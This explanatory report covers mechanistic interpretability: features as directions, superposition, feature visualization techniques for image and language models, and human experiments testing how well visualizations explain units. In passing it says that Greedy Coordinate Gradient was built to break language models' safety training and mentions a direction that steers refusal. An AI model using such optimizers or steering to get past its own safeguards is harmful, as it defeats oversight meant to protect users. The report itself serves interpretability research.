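# Reverse-Engineering Neural Networks by Feature Visualization, Probing, Superposition and Circuit Analysis

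## Neurons, directions and features: what researchers look for inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by starting from random values and gradually adjusting them until the network does well on many examples. The finished network may recognise dogs or write French, but none of its weights are labelled "dog" or "French". Researchers therefore work backwards from the weights, and from the numbers the network computes as it runs, to explain what it has learned. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

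Much of the work on reverse-engineering neural networks follows four lines, all of which rely on the notions of neurons, directions and features. Feature visualization generates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Probing trains a small model to predict some property from the network's internal activity. The theory of superposition explains how a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. Circuit analysis traces the steps that lead from features to an output.

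### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes its input from the one before. The list of all the activations in a layer is its activation vector. A layer of 500 neurons therefore maps each input to a point in a 500-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron.

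Much of the early work is on InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each layer applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. Each set of weights produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the pattern those weights detect occurs. A set of weights and its map together form a channel, which researchers usually treat as a single neuron. The connection between two channels in neighbouring layers may be a 5-by-5 grid of weights. At each relative position in the grid, activity in the earlier channel excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

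Language models today are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector called its embedding. Each layer then computes something and adds the result to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after layer $\ell-1$, the next layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

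(leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization). At the end, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Attn stands for a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP stands for a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

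where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the neurons of a transformer. In the field's jargon, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single head typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while one MLP layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

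### The neuron as a first unit of study

Neurons are the obvious place to start because the architecture already defines them. Each gives one number per input (or one map, for a channel), and it is easy to collect the inputs on which that number is high. Neuroscience also offered a precedent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) traces the early studies of single units to the "neuron doctrine", the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system.

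Sometimes the approach works very well. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of channels in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each channel responds to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these curve detectors, that detector's activation faded and the detector for the next orientation became active.

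The same network contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite the neuron contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, so the neuron is not responding to something subtle that cats and cars have in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is polysemantic. Its activation alone does not reveal which of the properties is in the picture, and its connections to other neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

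Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic, and that whole layers seem too coarse a unit of analysis.

### Directions and features

A second case from InceptionV1 suggests that a feature can instead lie in a combination of neurons. One layer has a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition and attributed it to the limited number of neurons available.

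A direction is a combination of neurons, represented by a fixed vector in activation space. To measure how far an activation vector extends along a direction, researchers project it onto that direction by taking its dot product with a vector of length one pointing the same way. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis.

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "cat" along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and "car" along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. A cat of strength 3 gives the activation vector $(2.1, 2.1)$, and a car of strength 3 gives $(2.1, -2.1)$. The first neuron has the same activation in both cases, so it looks polysemantic. The two features can still be separated, because projecting onto the cat direction gives 3 for the first input and 0 for the second. Their directions are simply at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,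 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a rotation of this kind to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Polysemantic neurons can appear even when the feature directions are at right angles, whereas superposition in their sense requires directions that overlap.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that humans understand are features, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding network may have discovered that chemists have not. They prefer to define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding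 AI from the Inside*, add the requirement that a feature must have a causal influence on behaviour. This report uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve" or "French text", whether or not the network does anything with it.

The linear representation hypothesis connects features to directions. It holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, with the strength of a feature given by the projection. For a set of properties with strengths $\rho_1(x), \dots, \rho_d(x)$ on input $x$, and directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$, it says that

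$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

When features occur together, their vectors add, and a stronger feature contributes a longer vector. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from a feature's strength to the activation vector, to be linear. The feature itself can be a complicated function of the input. For example, "contains a dog" is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels.

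Word embeddings are the classic example of features stored as directions. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen", as though gender had its own direction. The way networks are built is another reason to expect this. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, while a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract.

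Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding linear features, however many, is little evidence about anything nonlinear. Sharkey and colleagues consider the strong form false for some models because of known counterexamples. The distinction matters in practice because a method that searches only for directions will miss anything stored in another way.

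Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis differently. They separate the claim that features add up linearly to make the activation vector from the claim that a linear function can recover the features from that vector. The first can hold without the second when directions overlap, because a projection onto one direction then also picks up part of the others.

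### Special and arbitrary axes

If features are directions, whether the neuron axes deserve more attention than other directions depends on the part of the network.

The axes of an MLP layer are special because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and a 45-degree rotation then gives $(0.7, 0.7)$. If the rotation comes first, the vector becomes $(1.4, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the layer's axes therefore changes what it computes, and researchers say the layer has a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

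*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether single units in an image network are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Earlier work had reported that they were not. The researchers counted how many distinct visual concepts matched at least one of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. They judged a match by how well the channel's most active regions overlapped with regions that people had labelled. After they applied a random rotation to the layer, the axes matched 80% fewer concepts, although the rotated layer held the same information and supported the same classifications. This suggests that single units are more interpretable than random combinations, at least in that layer.

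In the residual stream, by contrast, no nonlinear function acts on the coordinates one by one, and every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a weight matrix. For any rotation $R$, we can replace each writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $R\,W_{\text{out}}$ and each reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and rotate the embeddings to match. Each component then receives $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R h = W_{\text{in}}h$, as before, so the model behaves identically even though all the stream's coordinates have changed. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 to be more meaningful than any other direction. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes that are special because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

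Some dimensions of a trained transformer's residual stream can stand out from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter transformer with a 1,280-dimensional stream and found that between 20 and 60 dimensions took extreme values in a typical layer. If the features had been randomly rotated, such values would have been spread over many coordinates. Yet when they rotated a version of the model with a slightly simplified normalization step, its error barely changed, so the model did not depend on those axes. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so is sensitive to the choice of coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, later trained small models with plain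 gradient descent instead, and the special axes did not appear. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) presents evidence that the unusual dimensions help predict common tokens. For most purposes, though, researchers still have to find the directions of features in the residual stream before they can study them.

### The three claims of 2020

Olah and colleagues turned these ideas into a research programme based on three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them, such as the wheel and window detectors that feed a car detector. The third claim,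 universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

They acknowledged that they had much less evidence for universality than for the other two claims. They had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in several image networks, but described this evidence as anecdotal. The programme could continue without universality, but if every network had its own features, researchers would have to start afresh with each new model and might do better to concentrate on the few models that matter most to society.

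Feature visualization dates from 2009, when Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal generated inputs to excite chosen units. Probing developed in 2015 and 2016, largely among researchers who wanted to know what language models had learned about grammar. In 2018, Olah began tracing neurons through their weights, which led to the circuits programme. A 2021 framework by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues extended this work to transformers. The idea behind superposition, that a network may spread one concept over many units, goes back at least to Hinton's work in 1986, but *Toy Models of Superposition* first demonstrated superposition directly in small trained networks in 2022.

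### A scale of claims

Results from these methods often sound alike. "The model represents French" might mean that a classifier can tell French from English using the model's activations, or that the model would stop writing French if someone removed a certain direction. Shi and colleagues grade such statements by the evidence they need. In plain words, and slightly condensed, their scale runs as follows:

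1. The property is present. A predictor that sees the activations does better than one that does not.
2. The property can be read out. A decoder of a stated kind, for instance a single linear projection, recovers it to a stated accuracy.
3. Researchers have matched the property to a particular direction, the one along which the network stores it.
4. The network uses the property. Changing the feature inside the network changes the output, and does so by the route that the claim names.
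5. The property is part of an explained computation. The explanation correctly predicts what the network will do under changes that played no part in building it.

For example, a direction that tracks accented letters would predict fairly well whether a text is French, which would support the second claim but not the third. Even the true direction for French might have no effect on the answer to a sum, whatever the language of the question, so the fourth claim needs a separate experiment for the behaviour at issue. Shi and colleagues also list a sixth grade, which requires the network to behave as before when someone replaces the whole activation vector with a version rebuilt from the recovered features. This tests the features as a set and gives little evidence about any one of them.

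The claims are ordered by how much evidence each requires, and establishing a higher one does not automatically establish those below it. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, which is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour. The model may still represent refusal in other places and forms that nobody has found.

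## How feature visualization makes an image that excites a chosen unit

Feature visualization is also called activation maximization. Because it changes the input and measures the unit's activation, a successful image is direct evidence of what can excite the unit, but it does not show what later layers do with that activation.

### The basic procedure

Where training adjusts the weights, feature visualization keeps them fixed and adjusts the image instead. If $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large when the image looks unnatural, the aim is to find

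$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

The search relies on the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$, which gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. The steps are:

1. Start from an image of random noise, $x_0$.
2. Run the network on the image and record the unit's activation.
3. Work backwards through the network to compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.
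4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t}$$

5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of a search for an image that excites a target representing "golf ball" in an image classifier. The image starts as noise, then circular shapes emerge, and the final image has the texture of a golf ball. The search finds a local maximum, so another image might excite the same target more.

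Erhan and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2009 with almost no penalty. Later researchers kept the procedure and mostly changed the penalty or how the image is represented. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues produced faintly recognisable images for the output classes of a deep network by penalising large pixel values. Others used blurring and random shifts in 2015, generator networks in 2016 and a search in Fourier space in 2017.

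### Choosing a target

Any quantity that the network computes smoothly from the pixels can serve as $a(x)$. The common choices are:

| Target | Quantity to maximize | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Activation at a single position | The pattern the neuron detects, in one patch of the image |
| Channel | Total activation over the channel's map | The same pattern, usually repeated across the image |
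| Direction | Projection of the activation vector onto the direction | What a combination of neurons responds to |
| Whole layer | Sum of the squares of all activations | Whatever the layer already responds to, exaggerated |
| Class | The class's output score | What counts as evidence for the class |

Maximizing a whole layer produces the DeepDream images that Google researchers made popular in 2015. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, established the standard method, and most of its images come from maximizing a channel.

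For a class, researchers can maximize either the score $s_k$ or the probability that the network derives from all the scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probability rises when $s_k$ goes up, but it also rises when the other scores go down, so the search may remove evidence for other classes without adding any for class $k$. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that scores gave better-looking images, though they thought the probability might simply be harder to optimize. Scores have a drawback of their own. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image with a high score for "hartebeest" probably has a high score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. They recommend maximizing $\log p_k$, whose gradient is

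$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x}$$

The second term lowers the scores of rival classes, especially the most likely ones, so the image tends to show what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala.

Researchers can use directions to study combinations of neurons. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, the optimized image was a black and white mosaic. They also tried random directions, which often looked interpretable, but less often than single neurons did. Many recent targets are latents of sparse autoencoders, second networks that learn a large set of directions from the first network's activations. Flovik's golf ball is one of these. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) instead maximizes the summed activation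 of a group of neurons that contribute to a particular prediction.

### Why the bare procedure produces noise

Without a penalty, the search usually produces fine speckle and repeating patterns that excite the unit strongly but that a person can't recognize as anything. Engineers call these patterns high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that a network classifies as a bell pepper.

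Part of the reason is the sheer number of pixels. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$a(x + \delta) \approx a(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla a(x)$$

A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels consists of 154,587 numbers. If the activation responds almost linearly and its gradient with respect to each number has size 0.001, shifting every number by only 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 1.5. Many tiny changes can therefore raise the activation as much as drawing a real object would, and nothing in the objective favours the object. Goodfellow and colleagues used this near-linearity in 2014 to explain adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice that cause a network to misclassify them. In one well-known case, a network classified a slightly altered image of a school bus as an ostrich.

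Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert link the fineness of the noise to layers that shrink the image, either by skipping positions or by pooling neighbouring values into one. When the gradient passes backwards through such a layer, it reaches some pixels more strongly than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. They do not consider this a full explanation.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively offer another hypothesis in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Natural images contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five lowest-frequency edge detectors had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. If the next layer needs both kinds of information, it may have to give the weak high-frequency signals larger weights. The gradient passes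 back through those weights, so it would be largest for high-frequency changes.

### Penalties and random transformations

The most direct remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation of an image is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

One way to reduce speckle is to penalize total variation, a measure of how much neighboring pixels differ, which is large for speckle and small for smooth areas. Blurring the image slightly as the search proceeds also reduces speckle. Both methods also weaken genuine edges, so some researchers use a bilateral filter, a kind of blur that preserves edges.

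Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with a gradual shrinking of all pixel values, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. They also tried setting a pixel to zero if its value, or its estimated contribution to the activation, was small. After testing 300 random combinations of settings, they kept four that complemented each other. The one they judged best used only very slight shrinking and a blur every four steps.

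A different remedy is to require that the image still work after small random changes. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so the search in effect maximizes an average:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect when it moves by a few pixels, whereas a picture of a wheel does not. The 2017 recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, at every one of 2,560 steps.

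### Searching in a different space

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ turns the pixels into a list of complex numbers, one for each wave. Instead of changing pixels, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed a list $z$ of such numbers and computed the image from it:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $w$ multiplies each wave by a fixed factor, which is larger for low frequencies. This factor scales both the gradient that reaches $z_k$ and the effect of $z_k$ on the image. With plain gradient ascent, a wave with a factor ten times as large therefore changes 100 times as fast for the same gradient. Without the factors, the search would take the same steps as in pixel space. The method also separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

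This change, known as preconditioning, leaves every image available and doesn't alter which images are maxima, but it does alter the path of the search and so which local maximum the search reaches. The paper leaves open whether preconditioning merely speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden penalty. It still seemed to reduce the noise when all the other remedies were switched off.

A generator network restricts the search much more. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network $G$ in 2016 to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and then searched for the best code:

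$$h^* = \arg\max_h \,\big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

Changing one number in the generator's input code alters many pixels together, so the results have coherent shapes and natural colours. But a realistic feature might come from the generator rather than from the network under study.

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons to think that the generator does not hide everything. When they trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the optimized images had swapped colours too. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds, which suggested a fault in the network. They confirmed the fault by removing the bird from a real photograph and finding that the network's caption still mentioned one.

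Fixing the spectrum is a compromise between these approaches. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the 2017 method fails on modern networks such as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They averaged the spectra of optimized images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more high-frequency energy than in photographs. Their method, MACO, writes each Fourier coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of a wave and the phase $\varphi$ is its position. It fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases:

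$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

The choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. It halves the number of values to optimize and prevents the optimization from adding high-frequency energy. The only random transformations that remain are added noise and cropping.

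Fel and colleagues tested the images on six classifiers that had not been used to make them. For images generated from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, VGG16 assigned the intended class to 64% of those made with MACO and 30% of those made with the 2017 method. The other five classifiers also did better on the MACO images. This is good evidence that the MACO images contain features that several networks associate with the class. It does not show that people learn more from them, which would need separate tests.

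In the same experiments, removing the cropping and the noise more than doubled the class score, from about 5 to 11.7, but moved the images further from natural photographs. A method that enforces a natural spectrum could also hide a unit's response to something that natural images rarely contain. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside bias. The choice of constraint therefore depends partly on whether researchers want to know what can excite the unit at all, which a weak constraint reveals, or what is likely to excite it in ordinary use, which calls for a strong one.

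### Several images for one unit, and real images

A single optimized image can mislead even when it is clear, because a unit may respond to several things. Starting again from different noise often leads to much the same image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimized several images at once and added a term that rewards them for being different. For each image they computed a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

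$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}[x,y,i]\cdot\text{layer}[x,y,j]$$

This table describes the image's textures without recording where they are. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images, and is higher the more they differ. If $g_a$ is the table for image $a$, written as one long list and scaled to length one, the term is

$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

For unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1, the simple method produced eyes under a downward curve, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, but they all showed fur. Real images were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the diversity term sometimes adds unrelated details to make the images differ.

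A simpler alternative to optimization is to run the network on a large collection of real images and keep those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. Researchers call these top-activating dataset examples. Because the images are real, they need no penalty to make them realistic. One run covers every unit in the network and also finds images that activate a unit only moderately, which optimization normally does not.

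The main weakness of using the photographs that most excite a unit is that things occur together in them. If the top images all show birds on branches, the unit may respond to the birds or to the branches. The top nine images may also cover only part of what excites a unit. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose top nine images were all human faces, although it also responded to the faces of cats and lions. Another channel had only dog faces in its top nine but also responded to flowers on a blanket, and its optimized images partly showed this.

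The two methods work best together, with one suggesting an explanation and the other checking it. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines them differently. It gives a model images that activate a feature strongly and weakly, maps of where the activation occurs, and reconstructions made with the feature turned up and down. The model writes a one-sentence description of the feature, which is then tested by prompting a model to choose which of two images has the higher activation.

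### From edges to objects

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published images for every channel of InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet. The images show edges in the earliest layers, then textures and repeated patterns, then parts of objects, and finally whole objects. Layer 4a, for example, contains a unit for various curvy shapes as well as the one for fur, while a unit in the later layer 5a responds to several kinds of ball. The units' meanings do not progress neatly from simple to complex, though, since layer 4e contains the neuron for cats and cars from the previous section.

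Other image networks show a similar order. Yosinski and colleagues found edges and corners in early layers of a network much like AlexNet, and wheels, eyes and faces in later ones. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network had apparently learned to detect them because they help with other classes. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) report edges and fine textures in the early layers of MobileNet, a small classifier, then honeycombs and grids, then fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. They also found dots, lines and stripes in the first layers of a vision transformer. The researchers who made these images also wrote the descriptions, which are better evidence for a general trend than for the label on any one unit.

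### Why text is harder

The search can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. It can still adjust the token's embedding, which is a list of ordinary numbers, but the result will probably match no token in the vocabulary. Replacing it with the nearest real token can remove most of the activation, as researchers found in 2018 with the language model BERT. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens.

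Most current methods swap real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest which swaps to try. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to break through the safety training of language models, treats each token as a vector $e$ with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $e$ by the embedding matrix gives the usual embedding, so the gradient with respect to $e$ exists. If $e_v$ stands for a new token and $e_u$ for the present one, the estimated gain from the swap is

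$$(e_v - e_u)\cdot\nabla_e a$$

The method samples swaps from those with the best estimates, runs the network on each new prompt, and keeps the best one.

The resulting prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\leq i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

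Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $H$ measures how badly the model $m$ predicts each token from those before it. Since no single $\lambda$ suits every unit, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization keeps eight prompts, each with a different value of $\lambda$. They range from fluent prompts with modest activations to strange ones with high activations.

They applied it to a neuron in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", but also to the misspelling "exmaple" and to unlikely combinations such as "ie for example", some of which would be very hard to find in ordinary text. At similar levels of fluency, the optimized prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text. But the label "example neuron" holds only for activations above about 5, because many unrelated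 prompts produce lower ones. The search was also unreliable, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. When the researchers required fluent prompts, real text activated random directions in the residual stream slightly more strongly than optimized prompts did.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied why these searches get stuck and found that the gradient is a noisy predictor of which token swaps will raise the activation. Swaps that raised it were spread almost evenly over the sampled range of gradient ranks, although the best-ranked swaps included a few unusually large gains. Their method first builds several prompts by adding and inserting likely tokens, then improves them with both gradient-guided swaps and swaps that the language model suggests. It keeps separate groups of prompts so that one early success does not displace the rest. On 486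 sparse-autoencoder latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70% of latents and than Evolutionary Prompt Optimization on 79%.

They also questioned whether fluency helps. Three people rated how clearly prompts for 60 latents revealed the pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to Greedy Coordinate Gradient made no significant difference to the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. Prompts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret, even when they were gibberish. Fluency may still matter for other purposes. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, treats fluency as desirable because another of its aims is to find realistic text that brings out particular behaviours in a model.

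### Visualizing latents in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture from noise by removing a little of the noise at each of many time steps. This complicates feature visualization because a feature may be active at only some of those steps. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026), Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on a compressed version of the image. For each sparse-autoencoder latent in one layer, they found the time steps at which that latent was most often among the 20 most active. They then optimized the compressed image at those steps, with penalties to keep its values in the range that the model can turn back into a picture.

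Every test run that started from random noise ended in noise. The researchers instead started with a picture that the model had generated while they artificially increased the chosen latent.

Latent 9984 is their most striking case. The real images that activated it most had no object or texture in common, so a shared theme would be hard to name. The optimized images consistently showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, which helped the researchers see that the real images shared a diagonal composition. The starting pictures had no consistent diagonal structure, so the strokes probably came from the optimization.

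When the researchers targeted single channels of the same layer, the images were less coherent. One channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. This suggests that the latents were better targets than the channels, but the researchers judged the images by eye and studied only one layer of one model. The strongest image for latent 9984 also shows it outside its normal range, at an activation of 10.6 compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation.

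## How far feature visualizations can be trusted

An optimized image shows that a certain pattern can excite a unit, but researchers usually also want to know which ordinary images excite it and what in those images is responsible. A good visualization should therefore help people predict how the unit will respond to images they have not seen, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

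### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested people on channels from InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it as little as possible. The participant then judged which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the channel more. The reference images came either from the 2017 optimization method or from ImageNet.

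The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and without reference images they scored close to that. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, scores fell to 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph.

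Optimized images therefore give people some real information about a unit, though less than photographs do. But the test favours photographs in one respect, because the two pictures participants chose between also came from ImageNet. A participant shown photographs can choose correctly by spotting something that usually appears alongside the feature, such as the branch under a bird.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

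In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization has an advantage in this kind of case because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes rather than to the whole dog should do well at this task.

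The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two experts. Participants were right 68% of the time with optimized reference images. They were still right 60% of the time with no reference images, presumably because anyone can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. They did about as well as with optimized images when given photographs (66% to 67%), a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The margins of error were around three to five points, so the differences between these kinds of reference image could easily be chance. The visualizations helped a little, but the experiment gives no evidence that they are better than photographs at revealing causes.

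### Larger models and less extreme photographs

The results above all concern one network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the photograph-choosing test on nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and training sets of about 1 million to 400 million images. Larger models might be expected to do better because they have more units, so each unit might not have to respond to several things. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

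None of the newer networks had units that were easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1. Photographs gave scores of about 80% and were more helpful than optimized images for every network. Optimized images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version of the same network. Researchers had mostly tuned the optimization method on InceptionV1, which may explain some of the poor results with optimized images from newer networks, but not why photographs became no more helpful with scale.

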